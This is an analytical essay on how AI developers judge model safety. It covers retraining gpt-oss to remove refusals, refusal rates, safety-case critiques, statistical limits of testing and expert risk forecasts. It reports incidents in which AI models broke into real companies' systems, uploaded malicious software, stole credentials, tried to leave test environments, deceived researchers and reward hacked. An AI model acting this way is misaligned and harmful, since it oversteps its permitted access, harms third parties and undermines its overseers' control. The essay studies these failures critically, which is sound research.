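Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the new standard, but that the company had begun preparing because later models were increasingly likely to need it. Preparing early made it easier to be cautious, because a developer that had no classifiers ready when the tests came back unclear would have had a strong motive to call the result a pass.

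Detection probability matters less in this decision than in an ordinary inability argument, because Anthropic relied on its safeguards rather than on having found no dangerous capability. But people can miss flaws in safeguards too. Anthropic expected users to find new ways around them, and they covered only these weapons.

Anthropic also still claimed that its model lacked certain capabilities, since it said it had ruled out the need for its next standard, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy did not publicly do so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. That may answer the charge of a broken promise, but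 it doesn't tell outsiders what Anthropic looked for when it ruled out ASL-4, which they would need to know to judge how likely Anthropic was to find it.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI had no such middle option in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models and that it could not then add protections or cut off access. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions.

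Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated a model's danger by reporting how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say the "one key flaw" of such tests is that they examine only the version the developer releases. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore modified the larger gpt-oss model as they thought a capable attacker would.

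The researchers first gave the model extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused one. They then trained one version to browse the web and answer biology questions, including questions about errors they had deliberately put into laboratory procedures. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

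On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. Testers who looked only at the released model could have mistaken its refusals for inability.

The retrained model did less well at practical laboratory work. For one test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used that were not available online, then described what happened when somebody made a mistake. No model reached the benchmark of 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates. On another test of faulty procedures, every model scored below the median expert. OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in biology therefore depended heavily on the model's weakness at finding mistakes in experiments.

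OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had classified as below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, ran four more tests, and the two models performed about equally on average. This is useful evidence if the classification of o3 was right. But if OpenAI's testers underestimated o3, the comparison would lead them to underestimate gpt-oss too. Lee and colleagues warn that AI developers often argue this way from a baseline that nobody has formally certified.

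In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues examined their model's failures and found that it often misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches. Such failures are weaker evidence of inability than a lack of knowledge would be, because better software around the model might fix them. The researchers tried several such improvements, but none added more than four percentage points.

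Their standard test gave the model 12 attempts at each puzzle. They also estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. Someone breaking into a live system would probably attract attention long before that, but someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program at home could let the model keep trying. A score based on 12 attempts can therefore be good evidence against the first threat but poor evidence against the second.

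OpenAI tested for some threats more thoroughly than others. It did not retrain gpt-oss for its third category of danger, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it even with extra training. Ordinary tests supported this judgment, since the model did no better than OpenAI's earlier ones at software and research tasks. But OpenAI still chose not to search hard for a danger because it did not expect to find one, much as DOE decided that deep drilling for minerals was unnecessary.

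Outside experts reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined a recommendation to use a stronger technique on all the tests, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected it to add little on the rest. That may have been right, but the main purpose of the exercise was to draw out the model's ability, and the recommendation was about how to do that.

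In the model card, OpenAI conceded that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability," since better methods might raise the scores. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires an upper bound. Malicious retraining narrows the gap between the two bounds and is far better than counting refusals, but someone else might still get a higher score than OpenAI's researchers did. The researchers admitted that their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

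### When similar models are already public

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would not add much danger. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as capable, one more makes little difference. The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and found that at least one of them performed nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI did not retrain the competing models and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. At first OpenAI compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, which generally did worse in SecureBio's assessment. Two stronger competitors, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, happened to come out during the testing, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available.

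This reasoning can justify a long series of releases that nobody would have approved all at once. Suppose each new model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best public one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best public score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

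### Mistral Large 4 and a refusal rate

In October 2026 the French company Mistral offered a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, running on the company's own computers. It published the weights later that month, after three more weeks of training. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this training improved the model's scores in coding and cyber defense.

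Mistral promoted the model's skill at cybersecurity and reported a score of 51 percent on an index of how well a model can find, reproduce and repair weaknesses in software. Finding and reproducing weaknesses is also a large part of an attacker's work, so Mistral could not easily have claimed that the model lacked this ability.

Mistral argued instead that the model can distinguish defensive work from malicious work. On three public sets of harmful requests, the model refused an average of 96.6 percent of the cybersecurity requests. Mistral called this the highest rate it had measured for an open model.

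The refusal rate is useful to people who use the model as released, but it measures a propensity and gives little reassurance about a determined attacker. The model complied with about one harmful request in 29. If its answers to different requests were independent, someone who made 20 harmful requests would have an even chance of getting at least one answer. More importantly, Wallace and colleagues almost eliminated gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable, and anyone with the weights can do the same to this model.

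Further training may also increase a model's ability. It hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but three weeks of it raised Mistral Large 4's score on a test of command-line computer work by 13 percentage points, to 41 percent, and Mistral wrote that the gains showed "no signs of saturation." This is a reason to doubt a safety argument based on tests of the October version. An outsider with enough money and skill could continue training the model for other tasks, and those tests don't show how capable it would then become.

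A better defense of the release would compare the model with what was already public. In Mistral's chart, a DeepSeek model whose weights anyone could download scores 57 percent on the same cybersecurity index. Defenders also benefit from a model they can run on their own machines, without sending confidential code to another company. Both are reasons to think the release did more good than harm, and neither depends on the refusal rate. But the comparison with DeepSeek has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because it doesn't show how dangerous either model is.

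### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that much of the writing on AI safety cases has copied the name of an engineering practice without the substance. In their view, this writing treats a model as safe because the developer "cannot find issues" at the end. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. A developer who writes the argument after finishing the model risks producing "paper safety," a document used to approve a decision already made.

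They want developers to start with a list of hazards, try to eliminate or reduce each one while building the model, and record the risks that remain. This would help with the detection problem. For example, a developer that had removed dangerous material from the training data would have a reason, independent of the final tests, to expect the model to lack a dangerous capability.

The aircraft comparison has limits because nobody yet knows how to design a model's abilities as precisely as engineers design an engine. OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about biology by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general capabilities but whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology. Without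 that test, OpenAI could have listed the reduction as a safeguard and been wrong about its effect.

Barrett and colleagues are more concerned with mistakes inside the argument. Their checklist for developers includes a warning about circular reasoning, in which someone cites an evaluation as evidence that an AI system lacks an ability when the evaluation's designers had already assumed that AI systems lack it. For instance, testers may assume that a model cannot use laboratory software and leave the software out of the test. The model then does badly, and the developer cites its score to show that it cannot do laboratory work. Some of DOE's modelers made a similar mistake when they left fractures out of their models.

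Developers can also get a reassuring result by choosing a task that is too hard. A model that fails it may still have a dangerous capability, just as someone who loses to a chess grandmaster may still be a good player. Barrett and colleagues suspect that people who want to show that their own model is safe will unintentionally favor such tasks, and they suggest replacing an unusually difficult test with an easier one. They also suggest having challengers inside and outside the company search for flaws, much as a prosecutor opposes a defense lawyer. The two sides' biases may then roughly cancel out, but only if the challengers have enough time and access. OpenAI gave its outside reviewers much less than a prosecutor gets: a draft, unpublished details of its methods and a one-hour question session.

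Small doubts add up in a safety case, as they would across DOE's siting conditions. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a cybersecurity safety case that depended on seven components all being true. To be 95 percent confident in that part, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A full safety case would have many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them is false, so a developer could do better by supporting the same claim in several ways.

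The same example also shows how an argument that works for a hosted model can fail for an open one. Developers cannot test a model for a type of cyberattack that has not been invented yet, so the example relies on the developer to notice any new type and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues doubt that this would always work, since attackers try to stay hidden and executives may hesitate to shut down a profitable product. It could not work at all for gpt-oss and Mistral Large 4, because the developers cannot take other people's copies offline.

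### The release that OpenAI canceled

Developers can reply that bad test results do stop releases. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

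OpenAI's decision to give up a product because of a test is real evidence in the developers' favor, since it shows that their method can find a genuine problem and affect what they release. DOE's Core Team, by contrast, did not mark the site unsuitable under any condition. But OpenAI's decision was easier because it had released three other models that month, whereas DOE had no other site.

The cancellation is weaker support for inability arguments. The reported problems concerned how the model behaved, and OpenAI did not shelve it for crossing a threshold in biology or hacking. Testers who are good at noticing deception may still underestimate what a model knows about viruses. Catching one problem shows that the testers can succeed, but not how many other problems they have missed.

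AI developers could measure how often their tests miss a dangerous ability, and could do so much better than DOE could for its site studies, because they can create known cases to test their methods on. OpenAI's researchers have already built models with more dangerous ability than the public version. A developer could train such an ability into some copies of a model, teach those copies to refuse when asked about it, and give them to a separate team of testers along with ordinary copies. If the team found the ability in all of 30 altered copies, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the team would miss no more than about one in ten such copies. Abilities that a model picks up in ordinary training might be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher. The developer would still have a measured detection probability, which none of Yucca Mountain's evaluators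 had.

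## Predicting an AI model's behavior from short tests and earlier releases

Testers who had measured their own miss rate would know how thoroughly they had examined a model, but the developer would still have to predict months or years of the model's behavior from tests lasting days or weeks. DOE's scientists faced the same problem on a longer timescale when they had to draw conclusions about 10,000 years from a 304-day experiment.

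Developers also extrapolate from one model to the next. If a company's last four models caused no serious harm, the company may expect the same of the fifth, especially if it was trained in much the same way and gets similar test scores. Geologists reason like this when they use rock from one borehole to predict what the rock is like half a mile away.

### Twenty business days

In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest at least 20 business days of testing for most serious risks and most testing methods. This includes designing the tests, fixing them and analyzing the results, so the model itself runs for only part of the time. The code helps developers show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with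 the most advanced models.

A single test can be much shorter. Anthropic later investigated seven runs of cybersecurity tests on four of its 2026 models, and each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The number of trials is a better guide than the number of days, because a popular model may do more work in a day than its testers saw in a month. Measured in days alone, AI developers are far better off than DOE was, since four weeks of testing is about 8 percent of a year.

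### A thousand clean runs

The bound that applied to quiet years and clean rock samples also applies to trials of a model. If *n* runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 percent | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
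| 100,000 | 0.003 percent | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

After a thousand test runs without a failure, the true number of failures may be zero, but the developer cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses, which would be far too many for some kinds of failure.

More runs would help, but three million runs of ten hours each would take about 3,400 years of running time. With 10,000 copies of the model working at once, they would still take four months.

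The bound also assumes that the test runs are like a random sample of real use. Nobody can draw a random sample of what people will ask a model to do next year, so testers have to guess what those requests will be. A series of accidents in 2026 showed that such guesses can be far off.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic disclosed three of these accidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had been doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet.

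In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and broke into that instead. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the company's website was real but treated it as part of the exercise. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to access that company's database.

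An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and stopped.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. After more failed attempts to reach the target, the model broke into someone else's machine, read one person's private information, and continued until it had used up its allotted computing.

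Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which Anthropic did not discover itself. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. This time the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

### Rare in the records, common in the right test

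The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had gone wrong, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who made 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing any. The rate is rough because four of the six were repeats of the same exercise, and the review counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

Anthropic then deliberately set up a similar situation, with a realistic fake internet and a task that Mythos 5 could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software, in 82 percent of runs.

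Both rates can be accurate, because the behavior depended on an unusual situation. Suppose a model encounters such a situation in one use out of 20,000 and then misbehaves 80 percent of the time. It will misbehave in an average of one use out of 25,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs will probably show no misbehavior. Three runs in the unusual situation would have a more than 99 percent chance of showing it at least once.

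However, testers can only run the tests they think of. Anthropic's testers had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. Their audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious.

Short runs can also miss a failure that long ones would reveal. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Opus 4.7 took 2,074 actions and found the real company only after more than 1,800 of them. If the testers had stopped it after 1,000, they would have recorded no failure.

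The replication may not resemble real use either. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A high failure rate in a simulation might therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

The PyPI case makes this less reassuring, because Mythos 5 also described the real internet as fake. When researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that judgment in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

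The tests were also unrepresentative in ways that overstate the risk in public use. The models ran without the filters on Anthropic's public products, which would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. These are good reasons not to apply the 82 percent figure to public use, but they would be weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without filters.

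### Judging a new model by the old ones

In its July account, Anthropic reported that only its most recent model had stopped when it realized that a target was real. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. Its researchers later replayed the run many times from the moment the model had stopped, and the model stopped again in only about 5.5 percent of the replays. Its good behavior in the original run had therefore been mostly luck.

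The replication results for other models show how badly an earlier record could have misled someone. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to get out of its test environment during ordinary software work:

| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment |
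|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | 56 percent |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 percent | 70 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | 48 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 35 percent |
| Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 59 percent |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 percent | 26 percent |
| Opus 5 | 31 percent | 15 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0 percent |

Anyone who had seen only the first four models' results would have expected Mythos 5 to do severe harm in perhaps 20 to 40 percent of runs, but it did so in 82 percent. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order of the models, but this jump is too large to explain as noise. On the other test, Mythos 5 looked ordinary. (Anthropic calls it the model most likely to try to leave in the caption, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher on the chart.)

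None of these tests existed when Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5, and the comparison it did make was reassuring. It had trained two versions, only one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on tests of its behavior, but about as well as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

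A difference "within normal variation" may mean that two models behave alike, or that the test isn't sensitive enough to tell them apart. After the incidents, researchers scored both models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify carrying on. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4, so testing for this specific behavior revealed a gap that the general tests had made look unimportant.

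### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU code formally allows this kind of comparison. Under Samwald and colleagues' rules, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a *safe reference model*. The new model must score no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks," apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference in its design, behavior or safeguards that would probably make it more dangerous.

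A developer whose model qualifies can skip testing by outside evaluators before release, and doesn't have to give outsiders free access for testing afterward or publish a summary of its safety report. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and give the EU's AI Office a justification for the comparison.

The provision makes sense for a company that releases several sizes of a model together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic has shown that Opus is safe, it may learn little from repeating all the work for a smaller version with similar safeguards.

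The weak point is how a model becomes a reference. It can go through the full assessment, but it can also qualify if it was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025, the developer knows enough about how it works, and there are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable. An old model could meet that last condition because nobody had looked hard for such grounds. The condition contains the same double negative that made DOE's lower-level findings so easy to misread.

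The limit on benchmark scores keeps this from doing much harm. Models from before July 2025 are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a developer could not use one as the reference for a new frontier model. The provision is riskier for behavior than for ability. Mythos 5 did about as well as its predecessor on Anthropic's general tests of behavior, which were probably more thorough than a lightweight benchmark. The code does require a wide safety margin when a developer is unsure of the comparison. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or finish the full assessment.

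### When the pace changes

A track record is most useful while the process behind it stays the same. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

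METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. METR tentatively estimated that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

When progress speeds up, anyone who judges a new model by the last one has to extrapolate further. If a company releases a model every six months and the pace of progress doubles, each release reflects progress that would once have taken a year, or between 8 and 18 months using METR's range. This is true even if the company keeps the same schedule and procedures.

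The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, the extra distance would hardly matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case.

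The pace had changed before, however. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of ability began rising faster around 2024, apparently with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in AI is therefore more like the climate at Yucca Mountain than like radioactive decay, in that a few steady years are a poor guide to the next few.

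More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's replay experiments and also one of the best behaved. People who judge a new model by earlier releases can overestimate its danger as well as underestimate it.

### What changes after release

Unlike the rock that geologists test, an AI model can improve after testing if someone trains it further, as Mistral Large 4 did after its public preview.

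Further training can also change what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. None of the eight standard Claude models tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 attacked in 38 percent of runs. Researchers had trained that variant to be more inclined to *reward hack*, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a good score without doing the intended work. Anthropic deliberately made the hacking easy, so the difference was mainly in the models' tendency to attack rather than their ability.

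New tools can matter just as much. The Claude models broke into real companies with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. They needed no extra training, but they did need an internet connection, which their testers thought they did not have. A customer who connects a model to email, a bank account or a laboratory robot also gives it abilities it lacked in the developer's tests.

Samwald and colleagues anticipated such changes. Their code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, and an updated report when training, tools or extra computing materially change what a model can do. A developer that makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, but it might not learn of changes that other people make.

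### Faster feedback, and models that nobody can recall

AI developers have a major advantage over geologists because they can rerun an event under changed conditions, while geologists cannot rerun an earthquake with a different fault. Anthropic's researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, changed the evidence available to it, and observed what it did next.

They also learn about their mistakes in months instead of thousands of years. Anthropic found the problem, wrote new tests for it, and soon reported that newer models did better on them.

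But mistakes are found only if somebody looks for them. The break-in by Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. By the time it disclosed the first three incidents, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test.

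Anthropic's first search also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as serious. Finding known incidents is a sensible check on the method, but four is a small number, and a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

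Quick feedback is also less useful if the developer can't act on it, and withdrawing a model no longer works once its weights are public. The EU code expects developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its risks become unacceptable, and suggests holding back the weights at first as one way to limit those risks.

Suppose a model causes a serious failure once in 100,000 uses, people use it a million times a day, and the developer takes 90 days to notice. By then there have been about 900 failures. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off the same day. If it is open-weight, the developer can only publish a safer version and ask people to switch, and anyone who prefers the old behavior can keep the old copy.

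## Expert risk estimates in AI release decisions

A developer can count a model's failures only if they are common enough to turn up in tests or in use. No AI catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, has happened yet, so developers have to rely on opinion to judge how likely one is, as DOE did for volcanoes. Researchers have asked specialists for probabilities, but developers often state their own conclusions in words.

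### "Low" and "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would misuse their position inside a powerful organization, for instance by hiding security flaws in the organization's code, as "very low but not negligible." In April, after developing a stronger model called Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." In August, it raised its rating for *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

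The April rating shows that a risk can rise and still be "very low." The risk might have doubled from one in a million or grown tenfold from one in a thousand, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

Even the company's own writers can confuse "low" risk with "very low" risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Two months later, Anthropic's rating was "low."

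Verbal estimates of probability are also hard to combine. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all their behavior. It gave four lines of evidence, two of which made such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely."

Suppose a reader starts with an estimate of 50 percent. Each "unlikely" line alone would lower this to 20 percent, and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 35 percent. If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to 1.8 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. If they could all be wrong for the same reason, the estimate may stay near 20 percent. The real lines probably overlap, since one is experience with earlier models and another is Anthropic's assessment of the current ones, and the company presumably learned about both in similar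 ways.

### Sixteen employees

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the basis for one of these ratings, which concerned the risk that a model might do dangerous scientific research by itself. Anthropic wrote in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to) the point of being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The company considered this enough to call the risk "low for the time being," and rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low."

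Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work by itself had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so all 16 employees would have ticked that box even if they each thought the chance was 40 percent.

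Five participants chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

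Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If some of the other 11 employees had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed hard on the five employees it followed up with, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations. METR also objected to the form, which asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months."

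METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately show that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the rating, because it had found in its own tests that the model was incapable of such research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing it. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model.

METR was less sure about inferring risk from ability. Even if the employees were right about the threshold, the risk might not have been low. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction of the research would not have fully automated the work, but it could still speed up AI development enormously. Similarly, a lower-level finding does not establish that a site is likely to be safe.

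Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it redacted nothing. It had the same right over a short review of the August report's misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review was based only on the company's internal version of the report. A veto would make it easy to publish only favorable reviews. But METR was free to tell people that the earlier review was under way, so they would have noticed if it never appeared.

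### Asking specialists for numbers

The largest study of expert views on how AI might contribute to biological attacks is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 general forecasters with strong records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when the researchers asked them to suppose that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

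Most participants thought AI would not do that well on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Anyone who took the study at face value therefore had to use the higher figure almost immediately.

The experts also thought that safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers kept the weights of the most advanced models private and protected them against misuse, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. This estimate is directly relevant to open-weight releases, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from keeping the weights private.

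A median can hide wide disagreement. The institute later surveyed 77 people about the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those estimates imply an average of 5 and 1,000 deaths a year, respectively.

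This survey had an unusual advantage, because the researchers could check some of the other answers. A nonprofit called Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It gave one group only the internet and the other group the internet and AI models. The forecasters predicted the results before they knew them:

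| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median superforecaster (a person with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median of all 77 | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The percentages in the last row amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. A result that low would happen about once in a million trials if the true success rate with AI were 27 percent, and about once in ten if it were 10 percent. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the median forecast was too high, but not that AI gave no help.

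Forecasters had thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Making every estimate more cautious, or every estimate less cautious, could not correct both errors. The trial's result changed opinion about the larger danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimated probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their answers also moved closer together, but they may have learned something from the trial or only seen one another's forecasts.

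A researcher can also estimate the probability of an attack by modeling each step. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is only modest support for the estimate, because the report they reviewed already contained it.

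The organization SaferAI has used expert elicitation to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, whom the researchers chose because they were easy to recruit. The experts made their estimates in at least two rounds, with a discussion in between. For a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The process took weeks or months, so the researchers also tried panels of AI "experts," which they describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). These panels are quick, but if one AI model plays all the experts, adding experts may only repeat the same mistakes.

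Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero, so biology experts have to imagine attacks that have never occurred.

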